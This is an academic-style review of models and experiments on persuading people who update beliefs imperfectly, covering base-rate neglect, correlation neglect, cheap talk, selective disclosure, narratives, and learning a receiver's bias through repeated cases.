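Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, reach a similar result from a general theory of optimisation. They show that for any rule with a distortion function that isn't divisible, some sender gets strictly more from several stages than from one. Azrieli and Das point out that neither theorem shows how often this happens or how much the sender gains, which is why they study familiar problems one by one.

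### Empty rounds

Base-rate neglect shows how the prosecutor can gain by presenting evidence in pieces. A judge with α = 0.5 moves from 30% to 40% after one worthless report, and to 45% after another. He can wait until she is close to 50% and then present his real evidence, which by then can be very weak. Kobayashi shows that a second round helps the prosecutor at any β if α is below 1, and never helps him if α is 1 or more.

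| Rounds, all but the last worthless | Belief before the last report | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76 | 54 |
| 2 | 40% | 87 | 43 |
| 3 | 45% | 93 | 37 |
| 5 | 49% | 98 | 32 |

The table applies Grether's rule with β = 1. With enough empty rounds, the prosecutor wins nearly every case, whatever the judge initially believed. Kobayashi finds this outcome unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of rounds or using a different rule.

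The bead experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how large the drift is in practice. The fall in subjects' confidence after an empty sample corresponds to an α of about 0.84. If every empty report had that effect, five rounds would raise the conviction rate from 64% to 79%. Participants in the 2024 card experiment had an α of 0.98 and would hardly drift. People therefore seem much more vulnerable to empty rounds in some tasks than in others. An experiment with several empty reports in a row would be needed to find out whether the drift continues.

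### Cutting strong evidence into weak pieces

The strength formula of Augenblick and colleagues, in which people exaggerate weak signals and discount strong ones, is not divisible either. Suppose a persuader can deliver evidence that is 80% accurate either whole or as several weaker, independent pieces that add up to the same strength. The table shows calculated rather than experimental results, assuming that the receiver starts at 50%, judges each piece separately as the estimates from the first card experiment predict, and adds up the strengths she perceives.

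| Number of equal pieces | Accuracy of each piece | Perceived total strength (true value 1.39) | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.13 | 76% |
| 3 | 61% | 1.47 | 81% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 1.96 | 88% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 2.88 | 95% |

Perceived strength is proportional to the number of pieces raised to the power 1 − γ, or 0.24. She is about right with three pieces and overconfident with more, because with three, each piece is close to the strength she judges correctly.

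For the judge who starts at 30%, hearing the prosecutor improves her accuracy if he presents one report but reduces it if he splits his case into ten and stops at the first that clears the defendant. She is right 70% of the time if she never hears him. With one report, she convicts 57% of defendants and is right 73% of the time. With the split case, she convicts 74% and is right only 56% of the time.

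The evidence for the assumption behind these figures is mixed. Basketball fans overreacted to early baskets even though the baskets came one after another, and betting prices moved too much while the news was weak. In the experiments Benjamin pooled, people also gave more weight to signals that arrived one at a time than to samples they saw whole, though the experiments differed in other ways. But the subjects who watched dots on a simulated radar screen fell further behind the correct belief as the dots accumulated. An earlier version of Augenblick and colleagues' paper also reports that people underreacted to the number of signals when it was varied.

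Both patterns make sense if people who see many pieces together respond mainly to the proportion of pieces on each side, as they did in Griffin and Tversky's problems. Splitting evidence would then work best on someone who sees each piece on a different day and doesn't review them all together. None of these studies compared a single 80% signal with ten independent signals of the same combined strength, which would be the direct test.

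### Counting the same evidence twice

In practice, pieces of evidence are often not independent. Several newspapers may print the same agency story, and several friends may have heard the same rumour. A person with correlation neglect understands how reliable each source is on its own but treats the sources as independent. A persuader who controls the sources can exploit this error more thoroughly than any other discussed so far.

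The simplest method is repetition, which affects such a person like a higher β. If the judge starts at 30% and the prosecutor gives her ten copies of one report, she convicts 94% of defendants. Repetition is enough for any sender who wants the receiver to hold the same belief whatever the truth is.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a sender with enough signals can make the receiver hold any belief the sender chooses in each state, including a false one, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

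Their main example is a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong. Suppose a company is equally likely to win or lose a contract, and a client can bet on either outcome. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 2 if she is wrong, so she bets on an outcome only if she is at least two-thirds sure of it. Her dealer takes the other side of the bet. If he sends one report, it has to be right two-thirds of the time, because she wouldn't bet on a less accurate one. She then loses a third of her bets and breaks even on average.

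The persuader does better by sending two copies of a weaker report. If the report is right 58.6% of the time, two copies look to the listener like one report that is right two-thirds of the time, and she is wrong 41.4% of the time. Sending more copies of a still weaker report brings her error rate closer to 50% but never above it, because an honest report is right more often than not.

To get past 50%, the dealer makes the reports disagree. He uses three, each right two-thirds of the time. When the company is going to win, all three say so half the time. The other half, one randomly chosen report says it will win and two say it will lose. He reverses the pattern when the company is going to lose. Each report is right two-thirds of the time, as advertised. The client thinks the reports are independent, so when they disagree she lets one favourable report cancel one unfavourable report and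 bets according to the third. She is wrong half the time and loses 0.5 per bet on average.

With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, he can do even better. When the company is going to win, all ten say so a third of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, four say it will win and six say it will lose, and she concludes that its chance of winning is 31%. She is therefore wrong two-thirds of the time. With 100 reports, each right about 53% of the time, the same construction makes her wrong in 89% of cases. In those cases, only 53 of the 100 reports need to be wrong, because she treats a surplus of six independent reports as much stronger evidence than it is.

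The method requires weak signals, because two reports that prove opposite things can't both appear, while two nearly uninformative reports can easily contradict each other. As the reports get weaker, the dealer can arrange disagreements more freely, and the client's mistake turns a tiny surplus of reports on one side into a firm belief.

Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which the sender commits to a plan, has unlimited signals, and faces someone who notices no connection between them. A client who understood how the dealer's reports fit together would do very well, because each pattern reveals the truth. For example, two unfavourable reports and one favourable one always mean that the company will win. If half the dealer's clients understood this, he would lose 0.25 per client with three reports, break even with ten, and profit only with more than ten.

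The theorem also distinguishes correlation neglect from the errors that distortion functions describe. Levy and colleagues' receiver updates correctly on a single report, and the order of the reports doesn't affect her beliefs. Azrieli and Das's receiver errs from the first report, and order does affect her beliefs, but the sender can't always bring her to the belief they want, however many reports they send.

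*Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) models political campaigners who target voters with correlation neglect. It finds that the campaigners' best plan is to pair good news with conflicting news and sometimes to repeat bad news. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) summarises findings by Ortoleva and Snowberg that link correlation neglect to overconfidence among voters, and overconfidence to ideological extremism.

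### How common the error is

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for correlation neglect by asking students in Bonn to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each of that estimate and one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three estimates from the averages.

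In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the correct answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.9 and give too much weight to the 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The difference between the groups was in the predicted direction and statistically significant in nine of the ten rounds.

On a scale from 0 (fully accounting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median participant scored 0.68 in the main version of the task, even though everyone had passed a quiz on how the numbers were produced. Most people were near one end or the other, and those near 1 were mostly averaging the numbers they saw. Tripling the pay made people work longer but didn't reduce the error.

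The error depends on how complicated the problem looks. The median error fell to zero when the problem had two computers and one average. It rose to 0.25 when extra messages with no new information were added, although the arithmetic was no harder. When people worked with both the overlapping and the independent versions, which drew attention to the difference, the great majority answered correctly. The result also varies between runs. Enke and Zimmermann found a median of only 0.24 when they repeated the main task with a slightly different procedure.

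These findings suggest that many people won't notice when a persuader's sources overlap, and that pointing out the overlap would correct the mistake for many of them. In the experiment, nobody chose which computer's estimate would be repeated, so the errors averaged out to zero over many rounds. A persuader would repeat the estimate that suited him, so in this respect the experiment understates the danger.

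### People who don't add evidence up

Levy and colleagues' receiver errs by combining reports too readily, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe people who barely combine them. Suppose 1% of newborns have a genetic trait. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent given whether a baby has the trait. If a baby tests positive on both, the chance that it has the trait is 98.3%, but most people do not guess this.

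Test A raises the odds of having the trait from 1:99 to 7:3, so its likelihood ratio is 231. Test B raises them from 1:99 to 1:4, so its ratio is about 25. Test B's result is strong evidence for the trait because it raises the chance from 1% to 20%, although a 20% chance sounds like evidence against it. Together the tests give odds of nearly 58:1.

Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and Norwich versions of this question, describing the trait as very rare. Between 1% and 3% gave an answer in the correct range. About a fifth gave an answer above the higher of the two figures, as the correct answer is. Most of the rest averaged the two figures, took the higher one, or multiplied them, which gives 14%. The students were not paid for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein say they wanted to show that these rules are popular, not to estimate how many people use each.

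Such rules could also keep a jury from ever convicting. In one example, two jurors think a defendant has a 10% chance of being guilty, and each privately receives a clue that is right 90% of the time. The defendant is convicted only if both vote to convict, and each juror wants a conviction only if guilt is at least 8/9 likely. One incriminating clue justifies a belief of 50%, and two justify 90%. Jurors who update correctly can vote according to their clues, since each knows that their vote matters only if the other juror has also seen an incriminating clue. They convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who instead average the 50% from each clue stay at 50%, which is below the 8/9 they require, so they never convict.

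Averaging may explain both this error and the one in the Bonn experiment. Averaging independent estimates of a quantity is correct, but people who average overlapping estimates count the shared source too often. Averaging is also wrong for independent clues to a yes-or-no question, because agreement between the clues is itself evidence.

Averaging also protects people from the dealer. A client who averages never becomes more convinced than the strongest single report would make her, so ten reports that are each 60% accurate can't take her past 60%, and she doesn't bet. Splitting the evidence doesn't persuade her either, since ten pieces that each justify 53.5% leave her at 53.5%. A persuader would want to show her one strong report, because weaker supporting evidence would dilute it. With someone who judges each piece separately and adds up the results, he would do better to split the evidence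 into many pieces. When Piccione and Rubinstein asked the same people about two pairs of test results, about 30% averaged both times, and roughly another 30% consistently used one of the other simple rules.

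## What changes when the persuader can lie, withhold or explain the evidence?

The prosecutor had to report every result, and the homeowner knew the true error rates of her boiler test. Most persuaders work under looser rules. A salesman may claim a result he never got, withhold one he did get, or report his results accurately and tell people how to interpret them.

### Two errors that look alike

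Suppose the boiler firm repeats its test until a reading comes back positive, and shows the homeowner only that one. She knows that the test is right 80% of the time, so she applies Bayes' rule correctly to the reading and raises her estimate of a crack from 10% to 31%. But she hasn't considered why the firm showed her that reading. It would have found a positive one to show her whatever the state of her boiler, so her estimate should have stayed at 10%.

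A homeowner who underinfers, with β = 0.5, stops at 18%. She is closer to the truth, although she doesn't suspect the firm either. Underweighting partly protects her from the firm, as scepticism would, but it also makes her underreact to honest sources. If a neutral laboratory had run the test once, she would still have stopped at 18%, when 31% would have been right. A sceptic would have believed the laboratory and ignored the firm. But a mild sceptic could also have reached 18% after hearing from the firm, so that estimate alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

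### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. A prosecutor who can only say "guilty" or "innocent" is limited to cheap talk. If the word "guilty" ever led the judge to convict, he would say it about everyone, so she would learn nothing from it. *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) points out that such a persuader never succeeds with a receiver who understands his strategy, although he could win 60% of his cases if he could commit to a strategy in advance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture slides (2024) list this among the standard cases in which talk can't inform anyone.

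A judge who overinfers is just as safe, because a worthless statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Base-rate neglect is more dangerous. If empty talk prompts the homeowner to update, as an empty sample of beads did in the experiment described earlier, then with α = 0.5 her estimate of the chance of a crack rises from 10% to 25%. She will then lose £140 on average by buying a £240 boiler to avoid a 10% chance of £1,000 in damage.

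Talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly align. For example, a client needs repairs, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1,000. Only her builder knows the right amount, and he wants her to spend £300 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and what that side wants her to spend.

If she updates correctly, he can't tell her anything useful. She would spend almost nothing if she believed him when he called a job tiny. Even on the tiniest job, he would rather she spent the £500 she spends on jobs in general, so he never calls a job small and she spends £500 every time.

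Now suppose the client underreacts, with χ = 0.5. When he calls a job tiny, she still spends about £250, because she leans halfway back to her starting figure of £500. On the tiniest jobs he prefers that to £500, so he is willing to admit that they are small. In the resulting equilibrium, he calls a job small when the right figure is below £100, and she spends £275. Otherwise she spends £525. Her typical error (the root mean square) falls from £289 to £258, because her underreaction gets her information from him that a perfect reasoner couldn't get.

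Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, prove that when receivers lean towards their prior beliefs, total welfare can exceed the highest level possible without that bias. They explain that the bias makes receivers' actions respond less to what the expert says, without corrupting the content of the message. If the bias is strong enough, plain conversation does as well as any other way of communicating, such as going through a mediator.

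The advantage depends on how biased the expert is. If the builder wants only £100 extra, he will tell a correct updater whether the right figure is above or below £300, and her typical error is £176. He will give the client with χ = 0.5 much finer detail, but she uses it so poorly that her error is £185 at best. If the builder's aims match the client's exactly, the client with χ = 0.5 is off by £144, while a correct updater makes no error. Underweighting therefore helps a client whose expert is so biased that he would otherwise tell her nothing, but makes her worse off with an expert she could have trusted.

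Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) note in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that senders in laboratory versions of these games persistently reveal more than the theory predicts. They found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling was the best response to what senders believed about their listeners, so honesty in these games seems to depend a good deal on those beliefs.

### Listeners who believe what they hear

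In 2007, Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani published a model in which credulous receivers take the sender's claim at face value, while wary receivers understand his motives. If there is no upper limit on the true value, the model has an equilibrium in which the sender always exaggerates, the wary receivers work out the truth exactly, and the credulous ones are deceived.

With squared losses, if the persuader wants his audience to act on a figure b above the true one, and a share q of them are credulous, he exaggerates by b/q, except near the bottom of the scale. Suppose a builder wants each client to spend £300 more than the right amount, and half his clients are credulous. He adds £600 to every estimate. The wary clients subtract £600 and spend the right amount. He would like them to spend more, but raising his estimates further would also raise spending by the credulous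 clients, who already spend £300 more than he wants. The fewer credulous clients he has, the less this restrains him. If only one in ten were credulous, he would add £3,000.

The wary clients learn more here than they would if everyone were wary, and the credulous clients pay for it.

Underweighting gives a credulous client little protection from a builder who knows about it, because he can exaggerate more. Suppose all his clients are credulous and the right figure is £400. He tells a client with χ = 0 to spend £700, and she does. He tells a client with χ = 0.5 that the job needs £900, and she also spends £700, because she moves only halfway from £500 to £900. Underweighting protects her only when the claim he would need to make is too high to be believed. If nobody would believe a figure above £1,000, he can't get her to spend more than £750, however large the job is.

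### Withholding and vagueness

Many persuaders can leave things out but can't safely lie, because buyers can check documents and courts punish false claims. Suppose a seller knows his product's quality score, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5, and wants buyers to think it is high. He can prove the score or stay silent. A seller with a 5 proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 does better to prove his score too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and each lower score, until buyers take silence to mean a 0. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman established it in 1981. It also applies to vague statements. If a seller proves only that his score is "at least 2", a buyer who assumes the worst correctly infers that it is 2.

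Unravelling can happen even when buyers underweight evidence. A buyer with χ = 0.3 estimates 4.25 when she sees proof of a 5 and 3.55 when she sees proof of a 4. The seller with the better score still gains by proving it, so sellers reveal every score. In this case, the buyer's underweighting makes her estimates less accurate and gives her no protection.

Sellers can mislead buyers with true statements if buyers don't ask why a seller is being vague. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) models sellers with scores from 0 to 5 and naive buyers who take silence to mean an average score and "at least 2" to mean the middle of the range, 3.5. A seller's best strategy is then to prove only that the score is at least its true value, as a college ranked tenth does when it calls itself a top-ten college. If a rule required sellers to give the exact score or nothing, and half the buyers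 were naive, sellers with a 0 or a 1 would stay silent and the others would disclose. Naive buyers' average error would fall from 1.25 points to 0.67, while sophisticated buyers' would rise from zero to 0.17.

In an experiment by Deversi and colleagues, some senders could disclose any range containing the true score and others only the exact score. Senders who could be vague mostly did so as the model predicts. Receivers fell into two distinct groups, and the naive ones made fewer mistakes when senders could not be vague. But in the raw data, receivers as a whole were no more accurate in that case. Deversi and colleagues found a difference only when they kept just the two-thirds of senders who followed the theory exactly, or dropped 12 of the 1,185 observations, in which a sender with the top score had stayed silent. The experiment is better evidence that vagueness fools some people than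 that banning it would improve accuracy overall.

A naive buyer who also underreacts estimates scores slightly more accurately than one who doesn't. With χ = 0.3, she hears "at least 2" and estimates 3.2 instead of 3.5. Her average error over all six scores falls only from 1.25 to 1.16, because she also lowers her estimates of the best products.

### Scepticism that depends on the answer

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) tested whether people are less suspicious when suspicion would lead them to an unpleasant conclusion. They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, who took a short IQ test and then played ten rounds of a game as sender or receiver, with a new partner each time and no feedback. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver any run of consecutive numbers that included it. The receiver guessed the number and earned up to €5, less the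 size of the error.

For some receivers, the number was their rank on the IQ test in a group of five, with 1 the best, and for others it was a meaningless rank. Senders never knew which. Some senders earned more when the guess was high and others when it was low. A sender who wanted low guesses could therefore be trying to make a receiver's IQ rank look good without knowing that the number was her IQ rank. If she saw "1, 2 or 3" from him, she should have concluded that she had come third.

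Hagenbach and Saucet scored scepticism from 0 to 1, with 1 for the guess that was least favourable to the sender.

| What the receiver should have concluded | Average scepticism | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| High number, meaningless rank | 0.58 | €1.19 |
| High number, she did badly on the IQ test | 0.47 | €1.35 |
| Low number, meaningless rank | 0.64 | €0.95 |
| Low number, she did well on the IQ test | 0.69 | €0.79 |

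Receivers were clearly less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion was unflattering to them. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Receivers who saw flattering messages about their IQ rank also made the sceptical guess less often when it meant they had come fourth or fifth than when it meant they had come second or third.

In 98% of rounds the receiver's guess lay within the range the sender had proved. So receivers understood the evidence, and their mistake was not asking why the sender had chosen that range. Part of the fall in scepticism could still be sound reasoning. Flattering senders used the expected strategy only 71% of the time, so a receiver with good reason to think she had done well was justified in leaning towards a better rank. Receivers who had rated themselves highly before the game were indeed less sceptical of flattering messages.

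### Good news that is better left unsaid

Unravelling assumes that favourable evidence raises the receiver's opinion. Benjamin and colleagues show that base-rate neglect can break this assumption. For any favourable evidence short of proof, a receiver who neglects base rates ends up less convinced if her prior is strong enough, because she discounts the prior by more than the evidence adds.

In a problem that Bar-Hillel set in 1980, eight of ten urns held mostly blue beads, and three of the four beads drawn from a randomly chosen urn were blue. The probability that this urn was mostly blue is 97%. The most common answer, given by 14 of 54 subjects, was 75%, which is lower than 80%, the correct probability before any beads were drawn.

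In their persuasion model, a firm may hold a favourable report, an unfavourable one or none. It can prove what a report contains but can't prove that it has no report. Its payoff is simply how good the customer thinks it is, and she understands its motives. If she updates correctly, the firm publishes good reports and hides bad ones, and she treats silence as mildly bad news. If she neglects base rates, there can also be an equilibrium in which the firm never publishes anything. This equilibrium exists when

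prior odds ≥ (likelihood ratio of a good report)^(1/(1 − α))

A customer with α = 0.5 is 90% sure that the firm's boilers are safe. A good report with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise her confidence to 95%, but it would lower it to 86%, so the firm withholds the report. An equally strong bad report should lower her confidence to 82%, but it would lower it to 60%. Silence leaves her at 90%, which in both cases is closer to the correct figure than she would be after reading the report. Given how she updates, the firm's silence helps her, but she misses the information that a correct updater would have got from the same firm.

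The conclusion depends on how she treats silence. Benjamin and colleagues assume that if she expects the firm never to publish, she doesn't update when she hears nothing. If she expects it to publish good reports, she counts silence against it. Suppose the firm has a good report 60% of the time if its boilers are safe and 30% if they aren't, with the figures reversed for a bad report. Silence would then leave her 63% confident that the boilers are safe, while a good report would leave her 86% confident, so the firm would publish it. The same people and reports can therefore lead to either silence or publication. An earlier draft of the paper also found that the silence ends when a rival gains from lowering her opinion of the firm, because one of the two will always want to publish.

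The size of α matters even more. With a likelihood ratio of 2 and α = 0.5, the firm gains by withholding the report only if the customer starts out more than 80% sure. That threshold falls to 77% at α = 0.43, Benjamin's estimate for paid subjects, and rises to 99.7% at α = 0.88, his average for signals shown one after another.

Benjamin and colleagues also describe the opposite trick. A persuader whom the audience distrusts may be willing to reveal bad news, because any news leads the audience to give less weight to its low opinion. Suppose a customer thinks a firm has a 10% chance of being good. If she hears nothing, her estimate stays at 10%, but after an unfavourable report with a likelihood ratio of one-half, it rises to 14%.

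### Explaining facts that everyone can see

A persuader may not need any evidence of his own. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), both sides can see the facts, and the persuader offers an explanation of how the facts came about. The receiver compares it with the explanation she already had, adopts the one that makes the facts more likely given her prior, and then applies Bayes' rule.

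In their example, an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. By default she assumes, correctly, that one rate governs all five start-ups. A promoter tells her that the entrepreneur changed at some point and that only the start-ups since then count.

| Ventures that count | Probability of this record under the explanation | Predicted chance that the next one succeeds |
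|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 1.7% | 57% |
| Last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| Last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| Last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Last one | 1.7% | 67% |

The promoter's favorite explanation also fits the record best, five times as well as the true one. Telling the investor the truth doesn't help her, because she already believes it and gives it up for the explanation that fits better. An explanation fitted to the record after the event will often match it more closely than the true one, particularly when the record owes a lot to chance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the investor doesn't allow for the promoter's freedom to choose his explanation after seeing the facts, and that she judges explanations but doesn't invent her own.

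The homeowner accepts the firm's explanation only if it fits the facts at least as well as her own, which limits how far it can move her belief. If her boiler hums, and she thinks that 60% of boilers hum whether or not they are cracked, the firm's explanation has to make humming at least 60% likely overall. The strongest case the firm can make for a crack is that all cracked boilers hum, along with just enough sound ones to reach 60%. Her belief in a crack then rises from 10% to 10/60, or 17%. In general, it can't exceed her prior divided by the probability that her own explanation gives to the facts, so people are easiest to mislead about things that surprised them. If she had thought that only 5% of boilers hum, the firm could have convinced her completely by telling her that every cracked boiler hums and no sound one does.

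Underweighting partly protects people here. If the investor has χ = 0.3, the promoter's story raises her belief to 71% instead of 80%, still well above the correct 57%. Base-rate neglect makes matters worse if people also underweight the prior when they judge explanations. The homeowner with α = 0.5 treats her 10% prior as 25%, so the firm can raise her belief to 25/60, or 42%. She then buys the £400 boiler because of an uninformative hum, and loses £300 on average.

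Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily bring out the truth. Each persuader needs a story that fits the facts better than his rivals' stories do. The story that fits best implies that the facts were bound to happen whatever the state of the world, so it gives the receiver no reason to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why people seem stubborn in general but change their beliefs a lot when they hear from only one persuader. On this account, a person who weighs the news correctly can still underreact to it because she has heard too many competing explanations that fit it well.

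### Stories that have to hang together

The firm in the last example can change its story to suit the facts. If the boiler hums, the firm says that cracked boilers hum. If it is quiet, the firm says that cracked boilers go quiet. Since the homeowner thinks 40% of boilers are quiet, the second story raises her belief that hers is cracked to 10/40, or 25%. Her belief rises whether the boiler hums or not, and averages 20%, twice her prior. Both stories are consistent with the true frequency of humming, so knowing that frequency doesn't protect her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that this kind of knowledge does not by itself constrain persuaders further.

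The firm would be more limited if the buyer insisted on one story that covers both humming and quiet boilers. A story that makes humming a bad sign would then have to make quiet a good one, and her beliefs would average 10% again. The economist Alessandro Ispano has studied limits of this kind. At a price of £160, a firm that can switch stories sells to her every time, and she loses £60 on average. If it has to stick to one story, it can sell to her at most 60% of the time, and her average loss falls to £36. The firm can still choose a false story, as long as it is coherent.

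A persuader can also mislead by explaining only part of what people see. In the model of Eliaz and colleagues, messages have several parts, and the receiver understands only the parts that someone explains to her. In their example, a general manager meets an employee, and the head of human resources then interprets the meeting for her. Suppose the employee has a 40% chance of promotion and will work hard only if she thinks it is at least 50%. When she is going to be promoted, the manager is warm and his handshake is firm. When she isn't, he shows only one of these signs, chosen at random. The head of human resources explains only one good sign, and says truthfully that it always precedes a promotion and appears half the time otherwise. The employee works out a 57% chance and works hard in every case, so the manager doesn't need commitment. An employee with β = 0.5 would have reached only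 49% and would not have worked hard.

Keeping the persuader's motives in mind might not always help these receivers. In *Strategic communication of narratives*, Bauch and Foerster (2024) study a sender who knows which explanation of the facts is true and a receiver who knows that the sender has reasons to slant it. They prove that the sender does better with a naive receiver, whichever explanation is true. But the receiver would sometimes rather be naive too, because her suspicion can block advice that would have helped them both.

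Suppose an investor can read a company's record in two ways, one justifying an investment of £57,000 and the other £80,000. Her adviser knows which is right, but always wants her to invest £15,000 more than the correct amount. If £57,000 is right, he wants £72,000, which is closer to £80,000 than to £57,000, so he recommends £80,000 in either case. A wary investor realises this, ignores him and chooses the reading that seems to fit the record better. If she chooses the smaller figure, she is right when £57,000 is correct, but invests £23,000 too little when £80,000 is correct, which neither of them wants. A naive investor who accepts his reading is right when £80,000 is correct, but invests £23,000 too much when £57,000 is. She does better than the wary investor if the larger figure is right more often than not, but neither investor can know whether it is.

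## Can persuaders find and use these errors in practice?

The prosecutor has to know that the judge has β = 2 to benefit from it, and most of the calculations so far have assumed that he does. Real persuaders seldom know the receiver's β, and if they guess wrong they can lose every case. They can protect themselves by bringing stronger evidence, or they can study the receiver's past choices. Laboratory experiments show how well ordinary people do each of these.

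### Stronger evidence as insurance

De Clippel and Zhang consider a prosecutor who is confident that the judge's belief will fall within ten percentage points of the correct one, and who plans for the worst case. She convicts at 50%, so he designs reports that justify 60%. If he aimed at exactly 50% and she ended up at 49%, he would win no convictions. Out of 100 defendants, he wins 50 convictions instead of the 60 he could win if he were sure she would make no errors. The ten defendants he no longer gets convicted are all innocent, so she gets 80 verdicts right instead of 70.

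Allowing for the judge's mistakes lowers the prosecutor's conviction rate even if she makes none, and it protects him only against mistakes no larger than he allowed for. If she underweights evidence with β = 0.5, a report that justifies a 60% belief in guilt raises her belief to only 44%, so she would still acquit everyone.

### A mixed audience

A prosecutor who has some idea of how common each updating rule is can do better than by planning for the worst case. De Clippel and Zhang show that he can average his payoff over the possible rules, then use the same graph as before to find the best evidence. The calculation is the same whether he faces one judge whose updating rule he doesn't know or a crowd that reads the same public report.

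Suppose a third of judges overinfer with β = 2, a third update correctly and a third underinfer with β = 0.5. The three groups convict once the correct probability of guilt reaches 40%, 50% and 70%, respectively.

| Probability of guilt the report justifies | Judges who convict on it | Incriminating reports per 100 defendants | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | β = 2 | 76 | 25 |
| 50% | β = 2 and correct updaters | 60 | 40 |
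| 70% | All | 43 | 43 |

The prosecutor's best strategy is to write his report for the most stubborn judges, and all three kinds then get 87 verdicts in 100 right. If he faced only judges with β = 2, they would get 54 right. The mixed audience protects them because he can't offer weaker evidence without losing convictions from the other judges. In an audience of only β = 2 judges and correct updaters, the β = 2 judges would have to make up nearly four-fifths of the total before he wrote for them. This protection disappears if he can tell the judges apart and send each a separate report.

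Audiences seem to be mixed. Gonzalez-Fernandez found large differences between individuals, though most of the biases averaged out across his subjects. A persuader who relied on that average and assumed everyone updates correctly would fail to persuade anyone who underinfers.

### Finding out from past choices

A persuader who deals with the same person repeatedly can learn about her χ from her decisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection Via Signaling*, study how to test whether a person's χ is above or below some level with as few signals as possible. To test whether the judge's χ is above 0.5, for example, the prosecutor can show her a report that justifies a 70% belief in guilt. A judge with a χ of exactly 0.5 would be undecided. If she convicts, her χ is no higher than 0.5, and if she acquits, it is higher. He can then test the middle of the remaining range, and seven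 such tests narrow χ to a range about 0.01 wide.

These tests are designed only to measure the bias, but a persuader also wants to win cases while he measures it. Pan and colleagues study a sender who faces the same receiver over many separate cases. He knows her prior and payoffs but not her χ, and he observes only her actions.

How much a persuader loses from a wrong guess depends heavily on its direction. A judge with χ = 0.3 convicts once the correct probability reaches 58.6%. If the prosecutor aims at 60%, he wins 50 cases in 100 when he could have won 51. If he aims at 57%, he wins none. Pan and colleagues compare him to a seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay, and who loses a little money by pricing slightly too low but the whole sale by pricing slightly too high.

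The obvious method is for the prosecutor to keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Many of those guesses turn out too bold, and each bold guess loses him about one conviction, because he discovers the mistake only when an incriminating report fails. Pan and colleagues' method, Safe Exploration, starts from the cautious assumption that the judge is as stubborn as a persuadable judge can be. The prosecutor weakens his evidence in equal steps until an incriminating report fails, then goes back to the last level that worked and starts again with much smaller steps. In terms of the weight the judge puts on the evidence, 1 − χ, the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before.

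| Step | Probability of guilt his reports justify | Level at which she acquits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55% | 55% |
| 1/4 | 67%, then 55% | 55% |
| 1/16 | 63%, 60%, then 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 1/256 | Ten levels from 60.1% down to 58.58%, then 58.42% | 58.42% |

The table follows the published procedure for the judge with χ = 0.3. The procedure takes about 34 cases on average and loses the prosecutor about four convictions. If he then settles on 58.58%, he loses less than one conviction in 10,000 cases compared with a prosecutor who knew her χ from the start.

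Pan and colleagues call the total shortfall against that better-informed prosecutor his regret, and they prove that it grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of cases. He loses a limited number of convictions in each round of steps, and he needs only one more round each time the number of cases is squared. He needs at most five rounds for a thousand cases and six for a million. With the middle-of-the-range method, his regret grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so it rises by a fixed amount each time that number doubles. Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can make regret grow more slowly than it does with theirs.

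With more than two actions, evidence that is cautious for one action may be bold for another. The sender therefore first runs a few tests like those of Chen and colleagues to narrow the range, however much they reduce his payoff, and then proceeds in small steps.

The persuader does not harm the judge by studying her. Each case is a single round of evidence, so Pan and colleagues' result that linear underreaction never makes persuasion harmful still applies. She gains while he is still cautious, because he brings stronger evidence than he needs to.

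### When the receiver is noisy, or clever

The method relies on a judge who never gives a verdict by mistake. The prosecutor drew a firm conclusion from each of the seventeen tests behind the table. If the judge gave the wrong verdict one time in ten, there would be an 83% chance of at least one misleading answer. A mistaken acquittal would leave the prosecutor bringing stronger evidence than he needs for the rest of their dealings, and a mistaken conviction could leave him with evidence that never works. Pan and colleagues list noisy feedback as an open problem. Their one simulation matches the theory, but it involves no people.

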